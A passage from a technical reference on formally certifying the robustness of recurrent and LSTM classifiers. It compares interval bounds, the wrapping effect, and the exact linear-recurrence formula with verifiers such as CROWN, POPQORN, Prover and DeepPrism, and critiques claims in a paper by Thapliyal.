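The limit on ℓ∞ changes, however, tightens as the sequence gets longer. A sequence of 64 steps with 32 numbers each has 2,048 coordinates, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a change of only 1/√2,048, about 0.022, in each number if all of them can change at once. With 256 steps, the figure falls to 0.011. If the attacker can alter only one step, at any position, the same radius covers a change of 0.177 in each of its 32 numbers.

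Certifying a change of 0.1 in every number of the 64-step sequence would require a radius of 4.5. Even with pA = 0.99, σ would have to be 1.9, so the model would have to classify sequences correctly with noise about 19 times as large as the change in each number. A model may manage this for a slowly varying sensor signal, because it can average over neighbouring steps. It seems less likely to manage it for word embeddings, since each step can carry information that no other step repeats. Methods for text usually randomise the words themselves by deleting, masking or replacing them.

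## What happens to intervals in a recurrent classifier?

Interval bound propagation tracks intervals through each step of a model's computation, and a recurrent classifier applies the same matrix at every step. If that matrix widens the intervals by 10% each time, 64 steps widen them by a factor of more than 400. The number of steps doesn't affect the guarantee from randomized smoothing, because that guarantee doesn't depend on how the model computes its answer.

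This growth is easiest to study in a recurrence without an activation function, where simple formulas give both the interval and the true range of the score. The derivations and worked examples below are original to this reference unless a source is named.

### Interval width and true width

Take the linear recurrence

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t, with output s = C h_T,

where h₀ is zero and the sign of s gives the class. Every number in every input x_t may change by up to δ. Let w_t be the vector of half-widths of the state's intervals after t steps. By the rule for a linear layer, the old intervals contribute |A|w_{t−1} and the new input contributes δ|B|1, where 1 is a vector of ones. So

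w_t = |A| w_{t−1} + δ|B|1.

Starting from w₀ = 0 and applying this T times, we get the interval half-width of the score:

δ · |C| (I + |A| + |A|² + ⋯ + |A|^(T−1)) |B| 1.

To find the true half-width, substitute each state into the next and write the score as a sum over the inputs:

s = C B x_T + C A B x_{T−1} + ⋯ + C A^(T−1) B x₁.

The input that arrives k steps before the end has the weights C A^k B, one for each of its numbers. An attacker can move every number by δ in the direction that raises the score, and no other allowed change raises it more. The true half-width is therefore

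δ · Σ ‖C A^k B‖₁, summed over k = 0, …, T − 1,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

This sum is well known in signal processing. In *Reliable evaluation of the Worst-Case Peak Gain matrix in multiple precision* (2015), Volkova, Hilaire and Lauter prove the same result for linear filters, which are recurrences of this form, and use it to limit the effect of rounding errors. They also remark that interval arithmetic does not give tight bounds for such filters.

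The interval formula uses |A| at every step, while the formula for the true width takes absolute values only after multiplying out each product C A^k B. This is the only difference between the two formulas, and it also appears in the deep linear networks that Mao and colleagues studied.

Both half-widths depend on the length of the sequence but not on the input values, so we can certify a prediction by comparing |s| with a single number computed in advance. To compute the exact half-width, we start with the row vector C, multiply it repeatedly by A, and add up the absolute values of its product with B at each stage. This takes about as much work as processing one sequence. A linear recurrence therefore has a certificate that is sound and complete, apart from rounding errors, and does not need the looser interval bound.

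### When intervals stay bounded

The sum I + |A| + |A|² + ⋯ approaches a limit exactly when the spectral radius of |A| is below 1. The spectral radius ρ(M) of a square matrix M is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it determines how fast the powers of M grow or shrink in the long run. If ρ(|A|) is below 1, the half-widths settle at

w = δ (I − |A|)⁻¹ |B| 1.

If ρ(|A|) is 1 or more and the input directly affects every coordinate of the state, at least one half-width grows without limit. The true range of the state stays bounded if ρ(A) < 1, which is a weaker condition because ρ(A) is never larger than ρ(|A|). *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) makes the same distinction for the iteration x → Ax + b, which converges in ordinary arithmetic if ρ(A) is below 1 but may diverge in interval arithmetic, in particular if ρ(|A|) is above 1.

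A simpler test uses the largest row sum of absolute values, written ‖A‖∞. If no half-width exceeds m before a step, none exceeds ‖A‖∞·m + δ‖B‖∞ after it. When ‖A‖∞ is below 1, the half-widths therefore never exceed

δ‖B‖∞ / (1 − ‖A‖∞).

This condition is sufficient, but it isn't necessary. Let B be the identity and

A = [[0.5, 0.8], [0, 0.5]].

The top row sums to 1.3, so the test fails, but both half-widths still settle. The second coordinate depends only on itself and its own input, so its half-width settles where w₂ = 0.5w₂ + δ, which gives 2δ. The first settles where w₁ = 0.5w₁ + 0.8 × 2δ + δ, which gives 5.2δ. Because the first coordinate never affects the second, the spectral radius of |A| is 0.5, and the half-widths stay bounded despite the row sum.

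A row sum also depends on the units used for the state. Suppose we store twice the second coordinate and adjust the matrices to match. The state update becomes [[0.5, 0.4], [0, 0.5]], whose largest row sum is 0.9. Every input's score is unchanged, and so are the limits that intervals give on it, but the classifier now passes the test. In general, some rescaling of the coordinates brings every row sum below 1 exactly when ρ(|A|) is below 1.

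### A rotation that intervals cannot follow

Now let B be the identity, C = (1, 0) and

A = [[0.6, −0.6], [0.6, 0.6]].

This matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks its length by a factor of about 0.849. The effect of earlier changes therefore fades, and the true range of the score stays bounded. But every entry of |A| is 0.6, so the intervals widen by a factor of 1.2 at each step, in addition to the new δ.

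| Steps | Interval half-width | True half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2δ | 2.2δ |
| 5 | 7.4δ | 4.3δ |
| 10 | 26δ | 6.3δ |
| 20 | 187δ | 7.6δ |
| 40 | 7,344δ | 7.8δ |

If the score is 0.3 after 20 steps, the prediction is robust for every δ up to about 0.040, but intervals certify it only up to 0.0016. After 40 steps, a prediction with the same score is robust up to 0.038, and intervals certify it only up to 0.00004.

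The loss begins at the third step. A change in the first coordinate of the state can affect that coordinate two steps later by two routes. Staying in the first coordinate gives a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and passing through the second gives 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36. These contributions cancel, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values and gets 0.72.

This is the same error as in the small network, where a box replaced a diamond. If the possible states fill a square with half-width 1, one step rotates and shrinks it into a smaller square standing on its corner, and the upright box around that square has half-width 1.2. The next step starts from this larger box, although the set of possible states has shrunk.

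Interval analysts call this the wrapping effect. As Krukowski and colleagues explain, it is familiar from programs that compute guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations, where smaller time steps make it worse. For example, if the state makes a full turn without shrinking, four steps of 90 degrees leave the box unchanged, because each step maps an upright square to an upright square. Eight steps of 45 degrees multiply the box's half-width by 16, and 360 steps of one degree multiply it by about 480. Interval bounds widen in the same way for a state-space model that represents a slow oscillation in many small steps.

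Even intervals that start out extremely narrow can grow too wide over many steps. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) uses interval arithmetic to prove how neural controllers behave over long runs. For one solution lasting 1,000 steps, the proof needed at least 163 bits of precision, about three times the usual 53. Some of the intervals' growth may come from the controlled system itself, since an unstable system actually enlarges small differences.

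Rotations are common in recurrences that have to remember or oscillate. Volkova and colleagues note that the matrices of linear filters often do not satisfy ρ(|A|) < 1. The gap also tends to grow with the number of hidden units. Krukowski and colleagues estimate that with 100 units, a random rotation widens intervals about eightfold per step. Keeping the intervals bounded would require scaling the matrix down by more than a factor of eight. The classifier would then retain very little information from earlier inputs, since an input from five steps earlier would have less than 1/32,000 of its original influence on the state.

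Matrices without negative entries avoid this conflict because |A| = A. Diagonal matrices with real entries, which many state-space models use, also avoid it because each coordinate of the state depends only on its own past. For both kinds of matrix, the intervals stay bounded whenever the true range does, but they can be wider than it. Suppose two coordinates receive the same single input and decay by factors of 0.9 and 0.8 at each step, and the score is their difference. In the long run, the true half-width is 10δ − 5δ = 5δ, but intervals give 10δ + 5δ = 15δ. This is three times too wide, and the ratio doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

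### Boxes less often, or other shapes

One remedy is to compute a new box only every m steps. The half-widths then follow

w_{t+m} = |A^m| w_t + δ(|B| + |AB| + ⋯ + |A^(m−1)B|)1.

For the rotating matrix, two steps make a quarter turn, which maps an upright box to another upright box. If intervals are computed every m = 2 steps, the half-width follows w_{t+2} = 0.72w_t + 2.2δ and reaches its exact value of 7.6δ after 20 steps. If ρ(A) is below 1, the powers A^m shrink towards zero, so for large enough m the row sums of |A^m| are below 1 and intervals computed every m steps stay bounded. Setting m = T and multiplying C into the products before taking absolute values gives the exact formula.

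Another option is to use a disc instead of a box, because a disc stays a disc under rotation. For the rotating matrix, a change of up to δ in each of the two input numbers has a Euclidean length of at most 1.414δ, and the length of older changes is multiplied by 0.849 at each step. The radius of the disc never exceeds 1.414δ/(1 − 0.849), or about 9.3δ. The true limit is 7.9δ, so this bound is less than a fifth too large. For other matrices, a disc can give a looser bound than a box, for example if the state varies much more in one direction than in another.

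Affine arithmetic, which Krukowski and colleagues adapt to neural networks, keeps the dependence between units that a box discards. It represents each unit as a linear function of variables that range from −1 to 1, one for each uncertain input number, and converts it to an interval only at the end. Opposite contributions of the same variable can then cancel, so the method is exact for linear steps. When a ReLU may be either on or off, the method replaces it with a linear function and adds a new variable to cover the error. Each step of a recurrent classifier also adds new input variables, so 64 steps with 32 numbers each require 2,048 variables, plus any that the activations add.

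Krukowski and colleagues also adapt doubleton arithmetic, a technique from differential equations. It stores one part of the set as a linear image of the original uncertainty and puts the accumulated errors in a box that can rotate. They recommend affine arithmetic for large feed-forward networks, where it gives bounds of similar size and is orders of magnitude faster. This comparison may not carry over to recurrences, because their state has a fixed size, as it does in the differential equations doubletons were designed for.

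For a linear recurrence, the exact formula makes all these techniques unnecessary. They matter when the recurrence includes an activation function, because the score is then no longer a fixed weighted sum of the inputs.

### What saturating activations change

Many recurrent networks apply tanh to each unit, which keeps every state between −1 and 1. The half-width of a state's interval therefore can't exceed 1, whatever the matrix. But an interval that covers most of the possible range is of little use for certification.

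Take the rotating matrix again, now with

h_t = tanh(A h_{t−1} + x_t),

and let every original input be zero, so that the original state is also zero. Near zero, tanh has a slope of almost 1 and hardly narrows an interval. The half-widths follow

w_t = tanh(1.2w_{t−1} + δ).

For δ = 0.001, the half-widths reach 0.18 after 20 steps and 0.58 after 30, and they settle at about 0.66. A smaller δ only delays this growth, and for any positive δ the half-widths end up at 0.65 or more. The states themselves stay within about 0.0094 of zero when δ = 0.001. The disc argument still applies to them, because the matrix multiplies Euclidean distances by 0.849 and tanh never enlarges them.

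Tanh shrinks intervals more where it is nearly flat. Its slope is at most 0.42 when its input is at least 1 in absolute value. If both units' inputs stay in that range throughout their intervals, a step of the rotating recurrence multiplies the old half-widths by at most 1.2 × 0.42, or about 0.50, so the intervals contract.

A single unit can use this to store one bit. Consider

h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t),

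with original inputs of zero. The state can rest at about 0.96 or at −0.96. Starting from 0.96, the lower limit of the interval follows l_t = tanh(2l_{t−1} − δ), which stays positive forever as long as δ is below about 0.53. Intervals therefore prove that the unit keeps its sign over a sequence of any length, even if an attacker changes every input by half a unit. For small δ, the half-width settles at about 0.1δ. The row sum here is 2, but the slope of tanh near the resting state is only about 0.08, so each step multiplies old differences by about 0.17.

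How much an interval grows at each step depends on the product of the weights and the activation's slopes over the interval. Those slopes depend on the input, so saturation gives no general guarantee that could replace a condition on the weight matrix. Unlike in a linear recurrence, two sequences of equal length can have very different interval widths. ReLU limits growth less than a saturating activation does, because an active unit has slope 1 and no upper limit, although a unit that is off throughout its interval resets its half-width to zero.

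### A toxic-comment classifier with limited row sums

Thapliyal used intervals to certify the linear toxic-text classifier from the first section. The classifier represents each word by 32 numbers, reads up to 64 words and has a state of eight numbers. The training data were 10,000 online comments, and the certification tests used 600 others. As above, δ limits the change in every number of every input.

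To keep the intervals narrow, Thapliyal added a penalty to the training loss:

λ · relu(‖A‖∞ − 1).

The penalty is zero while the largest row sum of absolute values, ‖A‖∞, is at most 1. Above 1, it reduces the absolute values in the row with the largest sum. Training ended with ‖A‖∞ at about 0.999 with λ = 0.1 and at 1.091 without the penalty. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that intervals certified.

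| δ | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

These shares leave out misclassified comments, so they are higher than certified accuracy as defined earlier. Thapliyal reports that the penalty did not reduce ordinary accuracy. At δ = 0.0001, the penalty raised the certified share more for toxic comments (from 24.2% to 58.8%) than for non-toxic ones (from 43.1% to 59.3%). At δ = 0.001, only 11.8% of the toxic comments had certificates even with the penalty. The toxic comments' scores were close to the decision boundary, averaging 0.14 among those classified correctly, and the interval half-widths at that δ were mostly between 0.11 and 0.18.

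The guarantees in the table cover changes smaller than most typing errors. Thapliyal compared δ with changes of wording by measuring the largest coordinate difference between the embeddings of word pairs. A δ of 0.0001 was well below the average difference between a word and the same word with a letter missing. A δ of 0.001 reached only the closest synonyms, and δ had to be about 0.005 to overlap with the main range of synonyms. The largest δ in the table is less than half that, and at this largest δ the penalised model had certificates for one correctly classified comment in eight.

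The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier, as Thapliyal acknowledges, because replacing a word changes one position, while the perturbation set allows changes at every position. If an attacker can alter only one step of a linear recurrence, at any position, the score can move by at most δ times the largest ‖C A^k B‖₁, rather than δ times the sum of these norms. In the rotating example at 20 steps, this lowers the half-width from 7.6δ to 1.2δ, so the same certificate could cover much larger changes to a single word.

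### Exactness and the supposed threshold

Thapliyal claims that step-by-step intervals are exact for linear recurrences. The rotating matrix is a counterexample, since after 20 steps the intervals give 187δ instead of the exact 7.6δ. The proof assumes that a linear map introduces no approximation error. This is true of the limits on each coordinate after a single step from a box, but the states reachable after that step generally don't fill a box, so the next step starts from a box that includes unreachable states. The paper's discussion of limitations also suggests that tighter bounds could certify more comments at the same δ, which would be impossible if the intervals were exact.

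Thapliyal also claims that ‖A‖∞ = 1 is "the exact threshold between certifiable and non-certifiable classifiers", and that beyond it certification becomes vacuous on long sequences whatever the method. The matrix [[0.5, 0.8], [0, 0.5]] has ‖A‖∞ = 1.3, yet its interval half-widths settle at 5.2δ and 2δ. The rotating matrix has ‖A‖∞ = 1.2, and although its intervals diverge, the exact formula gives a half-width below 7.9δ at every length. Thapliyal's proof correctly shows that the half-widths stay bounded when ‖A‖∞ is below 1. For values above 1, it shows only that an upper bound on the half-widths diverges, which does not imply that the half-widths do.

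| | One-way matrix | Rotating matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Largest row sum, ‖A‖∞ | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Spectral radius of \|A\| | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Spectral radius of A | 0.5 | 0.849 |
| Long-run interval half-width of the first coordinate | 5.2δ | unbounded |
| Long-run true half-width of the first coordinate | 5.2δ | 7.9δ |

Thapliyal also reports a sharp change in certified shares at ‖A‖∞ = 1 across models trained with different penalties. The theory doesn't predict such a jump at 64 steps. The row-sum bound on the half-width is about 62, 64 and 66 times δ‖B‖∞ for row sums of 0.999, 1 and 1.001, and about 2,900 times for 1.091, the row sum without a penalty. The penalty stops acting once the row sum falls to 1, so penalised models tend to end up just below that value. The apparent threshold may therefore reflect the gap in row sums between the models compared.

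Even the factor of 2,900 probably exaggerates the difference between the two classifiers. Without the penalty, 41.0% of comments had certificates at δ = 0.0001. With it, 48.6% had certificates at δ = 0.0002 and 36.9% at δ = 0.0005. The penalty therefore seems to have raised the tolerable δ by a factor of between two and five, whereas the row-sum bounds differ by a factor of about 46. This comparison is rough because the models may also differ in B, C and their margins.

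Results for different sequence lengths are inconclusive, because two experiments at the same δ of 0.0001 disagree. In one, the unpenalised model's certified share fell to zero by 32 steps, while the penalised model's hardly changed. In the other, the unpenalised model still had certificates for 42.1% of comments at 64 steps, and the penalised model's share fell from 99.6% at four steps to 62.9% at 64. The main results agree better with the second experiment.

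In that experiment, both shares levelled off beyond 64 steps. Thapliyal attributes the plateau to the distribution of margins, but intervals that keep growing exponentially eventually exceed any finite margin. The unpenalised model may have had a spectral radius ρ(|A|) below 1 despite its row sum of 1.091. A plateau could also appear if few comments were longer than 64 words. Computing ρ(|A|) for the trained matrix would help distinguish these explanations.

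The certificates are still sound, because an interval that is too wide still contains every reachable score. The experiment shows that the penalty makes this small classifier easier to certify with intervals, but not how much more robust it becomes. That could be calculated for both models from the exact formula, with 64 small matrix products. Training could also penalise the exact half-width, which would let the network use rotations and other matrices that make intervals too wide.

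### Comparison with other certificates

A recurrence written out step by step is a feed-forward network, and interval errors multiply in deep linear networks too. This weakens Thapliyal's contrast between the approach and methods for feed-forward networks, such as IBP and CROWN, in which the error supposedly does not compound across linear layers. CROWN's linear bounds would be exact for this classifier.

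Thapliyal's claim that randomized smoothing cannot certify individual examples exactly is true only in that sampling leaves a small chance of error. The smoothing guarantee doesn't depend on ‖A‖∞.

Thapliyal also compares the condition ‖A‖∞ < 1 to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a feed-forward network. The condition ensures that a step never enlarges the largest coordinate difference between two states that receive the same input. But the attacker changes the input at every step, and the effects accumulate. With ‖A‖∞ = 0.999, the bound on the half-width approaches 1,000 times δ‖B‖∞. A contracting state update therefore does not by itself give the whole classifier a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

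The paper's final comparison is with a linear probe, which averages the embeddings of all the words and applies a linear classifier to the result. Thapliyal states that such a probe cannot be certified at any radius. In fact it has a simple, exact certificate. If the probe's weights are w and every embedding coordinate changes by up to δ, every coordinate of the average also changes by up to δ. The score therefore moves by at most δ‖w‖₁, and an attacker can achieve this by moving each coordinate against the sign of its weight. The prediction is robust exactly when

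margin > δ‖w‖₁.

This condition does not depend on the number of words, so the probe accumulates no error over time. If only one of T words can change, the score moves by at most δ‖w‖₁/T, so longer texts are harder to attack this way.

Thapliyal's proof covers only the small linear classifier, not the larger jailbreak detector in the same paper, which word replacements defeated on direct requests.

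## How are LSTMs and other gated networks certified?

The exact certificate for linear recurrences does not apply once the state update includes an activation function, and intervals often widen too fast over many steps to replace it. Most verifiers for recurrent networks therefore use linear bounds, which track how units vary together. These bounds come from feed-forward networks and need extra work for the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, because it multiplies units together at every step.

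### Two lines around each activation

The best-known verifiers of this kind are CROWN, which Zhang and co-workers published in 2018, and DeepPoly, which Singh and co-workers published in 2019. Both start from an interval [l, u] for the input z of each ReLU. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU equals either z or 0 and needs no approximation. Otherwise it lies between two lines:

a·z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any a from 0 to 1.

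The verifier then works backwards from the score. For a lower limit, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. It repeats this layer by layer, a procedure called back-substitution, until it reaches a linear function of the input, w·x + b. Over an ℓ∞ ball of size ε around the original input x₀, the smallest value of that function is

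w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁.

In the running example, both ReLUs always pass their inputs through unchanged, so back-substitution gives the exact score, 2·x2 + 0.3. The x1 terms cancel before the verifier substitutes the input bounds, so it finds the true minimum, 0.1, whereas IBP gave a lower bound of −0.1.

Errors appear once a ReLU can be either on or off. At the input (0, 0.5), the same network has a score of 0.8. With ε = 0.3, the first hidden sum ranges from −0.1 to 1.1 and the second from −1.1 to 0.1. The true minimum of the score is 0.3, but IBP gives a lower bound of 0.2. The lower bound from linear bounds depends on a, the slope of the line that bounds the first ReLU from below.

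| Slope a | Area between the line and the ReLU | Lower limit on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.150 |
| 0 | 0.605 | 0.200 |
| 1/12 | 0.555 | 0.242 |

CROWN's rule sets a = 1 here, which leaves the smallest area but gives a worse limit than IBP. The best slope for this score is 1/12, because it makes the coefficient of x1 zero. So the closest line around a single unit is not always the best one for the whole network, which matters for several of the LSTM verifiers below.

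Linear bounds take much more computation than intervals. IBP carries one vector of limits forwards through the network. Back-substitution finds the intervals [l, u] for a layer of n units by carrying n rows of coefficients back through all earlier layers, and repeats this for every layer. For L layers of n units each, this takes roughly nL/2 times the work of IBP, or about 100 times for seven layers of 32 units, though parallel processors reduce the running time considerably.

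In a recurrent network, each time step counts as a layer, so computation grows with the square of the number of steps. Propagating the bound back one step leaves a term for that step's input and expresses the rest in terms of the previous state. The final lower bound subtracts ε‖w_t‖₁ for each step t whose input the attacker can change.

### Why gates are harder

The LSTM, short for long short-term memory, carries two vectors from step to step, a cell state c and a hidden state h. At each step, four separate linear layers compute vectors f, i, o and g from the new input and the previous hidden state. The cell then updates both states, unit by unit:

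c_t = sig(f_t)·c_{t−1} + sig(i_t)·tanh(g_t)
h_t = sig(o_t)·tanh(c_t).

The sigmoid function sig(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) lies between 0 and 1, so it works as a gate. The gate sig(f) sets how much of the old cell state remains, sig(i) how much new content enters, and sig(o) how much of the result the hidden state receives.

Each product depends on two variables, so a verifier has to enclose a surface between two planes instead of a curve between two lines. Suppose the output gate's input o ranges from 0 to 2 and the cell state c from 0 to 1. Interval bounds show only that the hidden state, sig(o)·tanh(c), lies between 0 and 0.67. The plane 0.38·c lies on or below the surface everywhere in that rectangle, so it gives a lower bound on the hidden state that rises with the cell state.

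Simple formulas give the best bounding lines for a ReLU, a sigmoid or a tanh on its own, but not the best bounding planes for sig(x)·tanh(y), whose surface is neither convex nor concave. An LSTM with 32 units has three such products per unit at each step, or 672 over seven steps, and each needs an upper and a lower plane. Any slack in these planes enters all four gates at the next step.

### Planes by gradient descent and by formula

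*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended linear bounds to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, another kind of gated network. Ko, Lyu and colleagues describe their method as the first to give recurrent networks a certified radius. For each product, it finds a bounding plane by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent. It then substitutes the bounds backwards through the gates and time steps to the input.

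POPQORN can certify robustness to changes at every step or only at chosen steps. Ko and colleagues consider the single-step case important for text, because the least noticeable attack may replace only one word.

POPQORN is slow because it solves many separate optimisation problems. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) reports that POPQORN took 46.78 minutes on average for a one-layer LSTM with 32 units that reads MNIST digits as sequences, while the paper's own verifier took 2.66 minutes. That is about 18 times faster, although the paper also states a factor of 23 for the same model.

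Cert-RNN avoids the optimisation by using formulas for the planes derived in advance, with a separate case for each range of the two variables. It represents the possible states as a zonotope, the kind of set that affine arithmetic describes, so it keeps track of how units that depend on the same input vary together. On a plain recurrent network for MNIST sequences, its certified radius was on average 1.86 times POPQORN's.

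Du and colleagues attribute POPQORN's looser results to interval arithmetic, but POPQORN's derivation passes linear functions back to the input, which also tracks dependencies between units. The improvement over POPQORN seems more likely to come from closer-fitting planes.

Cert-RNN also certified classifiers for sentiment, toxic comments and malicious web addresses. It used the word with the smallest certified radius in a text as an estimate of the word to which the classifier is most sensitive. In a comparison of defences, adversarial training increased the networks' certified robustness only slightly, while training on interval bounds increased it significantly.

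### Prover: sampling, correcting and combining planes

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents Prover, a verifier built on DeepPoly. To bound a product from below with a plane, Prover first uses back-substitution to find the ranges of the two variables. It then picks 100 random points in the resulting rectangle and solves a small linear program for the plane that lies below the surface at all these points and is as close to it as possible on average.

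Between the sampled points, the plane may rise above the surface, which would make the certificate unsound, so Prover calculates the largest violation exactly and lowers the plane by that amount. The largest violation occurs at a corner of the rectangle, at a point on an edge where the difference between surface and plane has zero slope along the edge, or at an interior point where it has zero slope in both directions. For sig(x)·tanh(y), Prover finds the interior points by solving a fourth-degree equation in sig(x). For sig(x)·y, the difference has no maximum or minimum in the interior, so checking the edges and corners is enough.

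In this basic version, as in the ReLU example, the plane closest to each surface may not give the best limit on the final score. The full version of Prover computes five candidates for each plane, one from points in the whole rectangle and one from each of the four triangles formed by its diagonals. After correction, every candidate is valid on the whole rectangle, and so is any weighted average of the candidates. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights for all products together to raise the lower limit on the correct logit minus a rival logit. Stopping the search early can leave a weaker limit but cannot produce a false certificate.

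Ryou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single LSTM step that has one input, ranging from −1.2 to 1.2, and two hidden units. The second unit represents the correct answer, so a certificate requires proof that it always exceeds the first. The closest planes give a lower limit of −0.11 on the difference between the units, and the learned combination gives 0.01, which is just enough. Direct calculation puts the true minimum at about 0.10, so even the better limit proves only about a tenth of the true margin.

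To compare Prover with POPQORN, Ryou and colleagues trained a 32-unit LSTM that reads an MNIST digit as seven slices, then searched for the largest change each method could certify when only one slice was altered. Both versions of Prover certified larger changes than POPQORN at every slice. For the first slice, POPQORN took an average of 2,160 seconds per image, compared with 65 for the basic version of Prover and 348 for the full version. The certified changes were smallest for the first slice, and Ryou and colleagues attribute this to its error passing through all the later steps.

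Prover was also the first verifier to certify realistic LSTM speech classifiers. One recognised spoken digits with 83.6% accuracy from recordings that averaged 14.7 steps, and another recognised 35 spoken words with 80% accuracy. The perturbation set allows every sample of the raw recording to change by up to a limit, given in decibels relative to the loudest sample. At −100 dB, this limit is 1/100,000 of the loudest sample. The full version of Prover certified 75% of the correctly classified words at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

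These changes are tiny. In a 16-bit recording whose loudest sample reaches full scale, −90 dB is about the smallest difference the format can store, and −100 dB is a third of that.

In the speech tests, Ryou and colleagues compared linear bounds with intervals only for the preprocessing, which squares values and takes logarithms before the LSTM receives them. They replaced the linear bounds on these two operations with intervals and left the rest of the basic version unchanged. The certified share of spoken digits fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB.

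### Flatter planes

RNN-Guard (Zhang et al., 2023) is a certified defence against attacks that change many steps at once. It replaces the zonotope with a shape called InterZono. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen et al., 2025) reports that this shape doubles the precision of verification. The paper's own verifier, DeepPrism, keeps Prover's framework but changes how it selects each plane.

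An upper and a lower plane over a rectangle enclose a block with a slanted top and bottom, the truncated prism of the title. The average height of a plane over a rectangle is its height at the centre, so the volume of the block is the rectangle's area times the gap between the planes at the centre. DeepPrism minimises

0.674 × gap at the centre + 0.326 × tilt,

where the tilt adds up, for both planes, the absolute differences between the height at each corner and the height at the centre. The team found the weight 0.674 by trying values in steps of 0.001.

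The minimisation splits into two independent problems, one for each plane, because the gap is the upper plane's height minus the lower plane's, the tilt is a sum of one part for each plane, and each plane has its own constraints. So although Lin and colleagues present it as a way to choose the planes jointly, it chooses them separately, as Prover does. The volume term isn't new either, because Prover already minimises the total distance from a plane to the surface. That distance differs from the volume only by an amount that does not depend on the plane, though Prover estimates it from random points.

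The new element is a preference for flatter planes. A steeper plane passes on more of the uncertainty in its two variables, as the line with slope 1 did in the ReLU example. A flatter plane can therefore give a better final limit even when it lies further from the surface.

The table shows how many of 100 MNIST digits each verifier certified at ε = 0.012. Each verifier bounded every product with one upper and one lower plane, and the input could change at every step.

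| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism took between 3.0 and 3.2 seconds for the seven-step network, slightly longer than Prover, and RNN-Guard took 10.9 seconds. On other data, the improvement over Prover was smaller. DeepPrism certified 46% of spoken words at −100 dB, compared with 44% for Prover. When every number in every word's embedding could change by up to 0.07, DeepPrism certified 59% of film reviews and Prover certified 48%.

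When both verifiers combine several planes per product, most of DeepPrism's advantage disappears. Lin and colleagues suggest that dividing the rectangle and learning the weights make the original planes matter less. How the verifier divides the rectangle matters more. On the MNIST network with four steps and two layers, at ε = 0.020, DeepPrism certified 20% of the images with four triangles, 54% with four smaller rectangles and 64% with sixteen. For film reviews with changes of up to 0.09, sixteen rectangles raised the certified share from 28% to 69%, but also raised the time per review from 25 to 253 seconds.

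### Splitting the units that do most harm

Combining planes still leaves one linear bound for each side of a surface. A verifier can also divide the problem into cases, bound each case separately and take the worst result. In the ReLU example above, the second hidden sum may be positive or negative. If it is positive, its ReLU outputs it unchanged, and with slope 1 for the first ReLU the lower bound on the score is 0.7. If it is negative, its ReLU outputs zero, and with slope 0 the lower bound is 0.3. The smaller bound, 0.3, is the true minimum, which no single slope reached.

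Each split doubles the number of cases, so splitting every uncertain unit in a long sequence would take far too much computation. The verifier in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) splits only a few units. It first applies POPQORN's linear bounds. If these fail, it uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output, to rank the hidden units whose input can change sign.

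The verifier keeps the five highest-ranked units and splits the earliest first, because tighter limits at an early step also tighten those at every later step. It then recomputes the later steps in both cases and splits again where the proof still fails, up to 31 splits in total.

Splitting a ReLU's input interval at zero makes the ReLU exact in both cases. For tanh and sigmoid, the best split point depends on the interval, so in the LSTM tests the verifier picks the point that minimizes the total area between the lines bounding the curve above and below. Lin and Hong argue that this never loosens the approximation. That is true of the area, but the ReLU example shows that a smaller area does not guarantee a tighter bound on the score.

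The experiments used plain recurrent networks on CIFAR-10 photographs cut into 8 to 32 steps and on handwritten digits recorded as 30 to 45 pen movements. The input could change by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε at each step. For each of 50 inputs, ε was raised in increments of 0.001 until the ordinary bounds failed to certify the input. The experiments then measured how often splitting could certify the inputs at those values of ε.

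| Data | Steps | Units | Recovered, ReLU | Recovered, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 64 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 64 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen movements | 30 | 16 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Pen movements | 30 | 64 | 10 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Pen movements | 45 | 64 | 3 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Splitting recovered fewer inputs as sequences became longer, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. On LSTMs with eight units, it recovered 38 of 49 MNIST images at two steps and 15 of 50 at seven.

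These counts probably overstate the benefit. An input counts as recovered if splitting certifies it at the first ε where the ordinary bounds fail, so the certified radius may have grown by as little as 0.001. The baseline also uses POPQORN's bounds, which Prover had already improved on. A comparison with Prover or GenBaB (a 2025 verifier by Shi and co-workers that splits general nonlinear functions) would show more clearly how much the choice of units contributes.

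### One proof for every step

All the verifiers described so far write out the recurrence and follow it through every step. In 2020, Jacoby and colleagues proposed looking instead for an invariant, a statement about the hidden state that stays true from one step to the next. If the statement holds at the start and every step preserves it, it holds for a sequence of any length.

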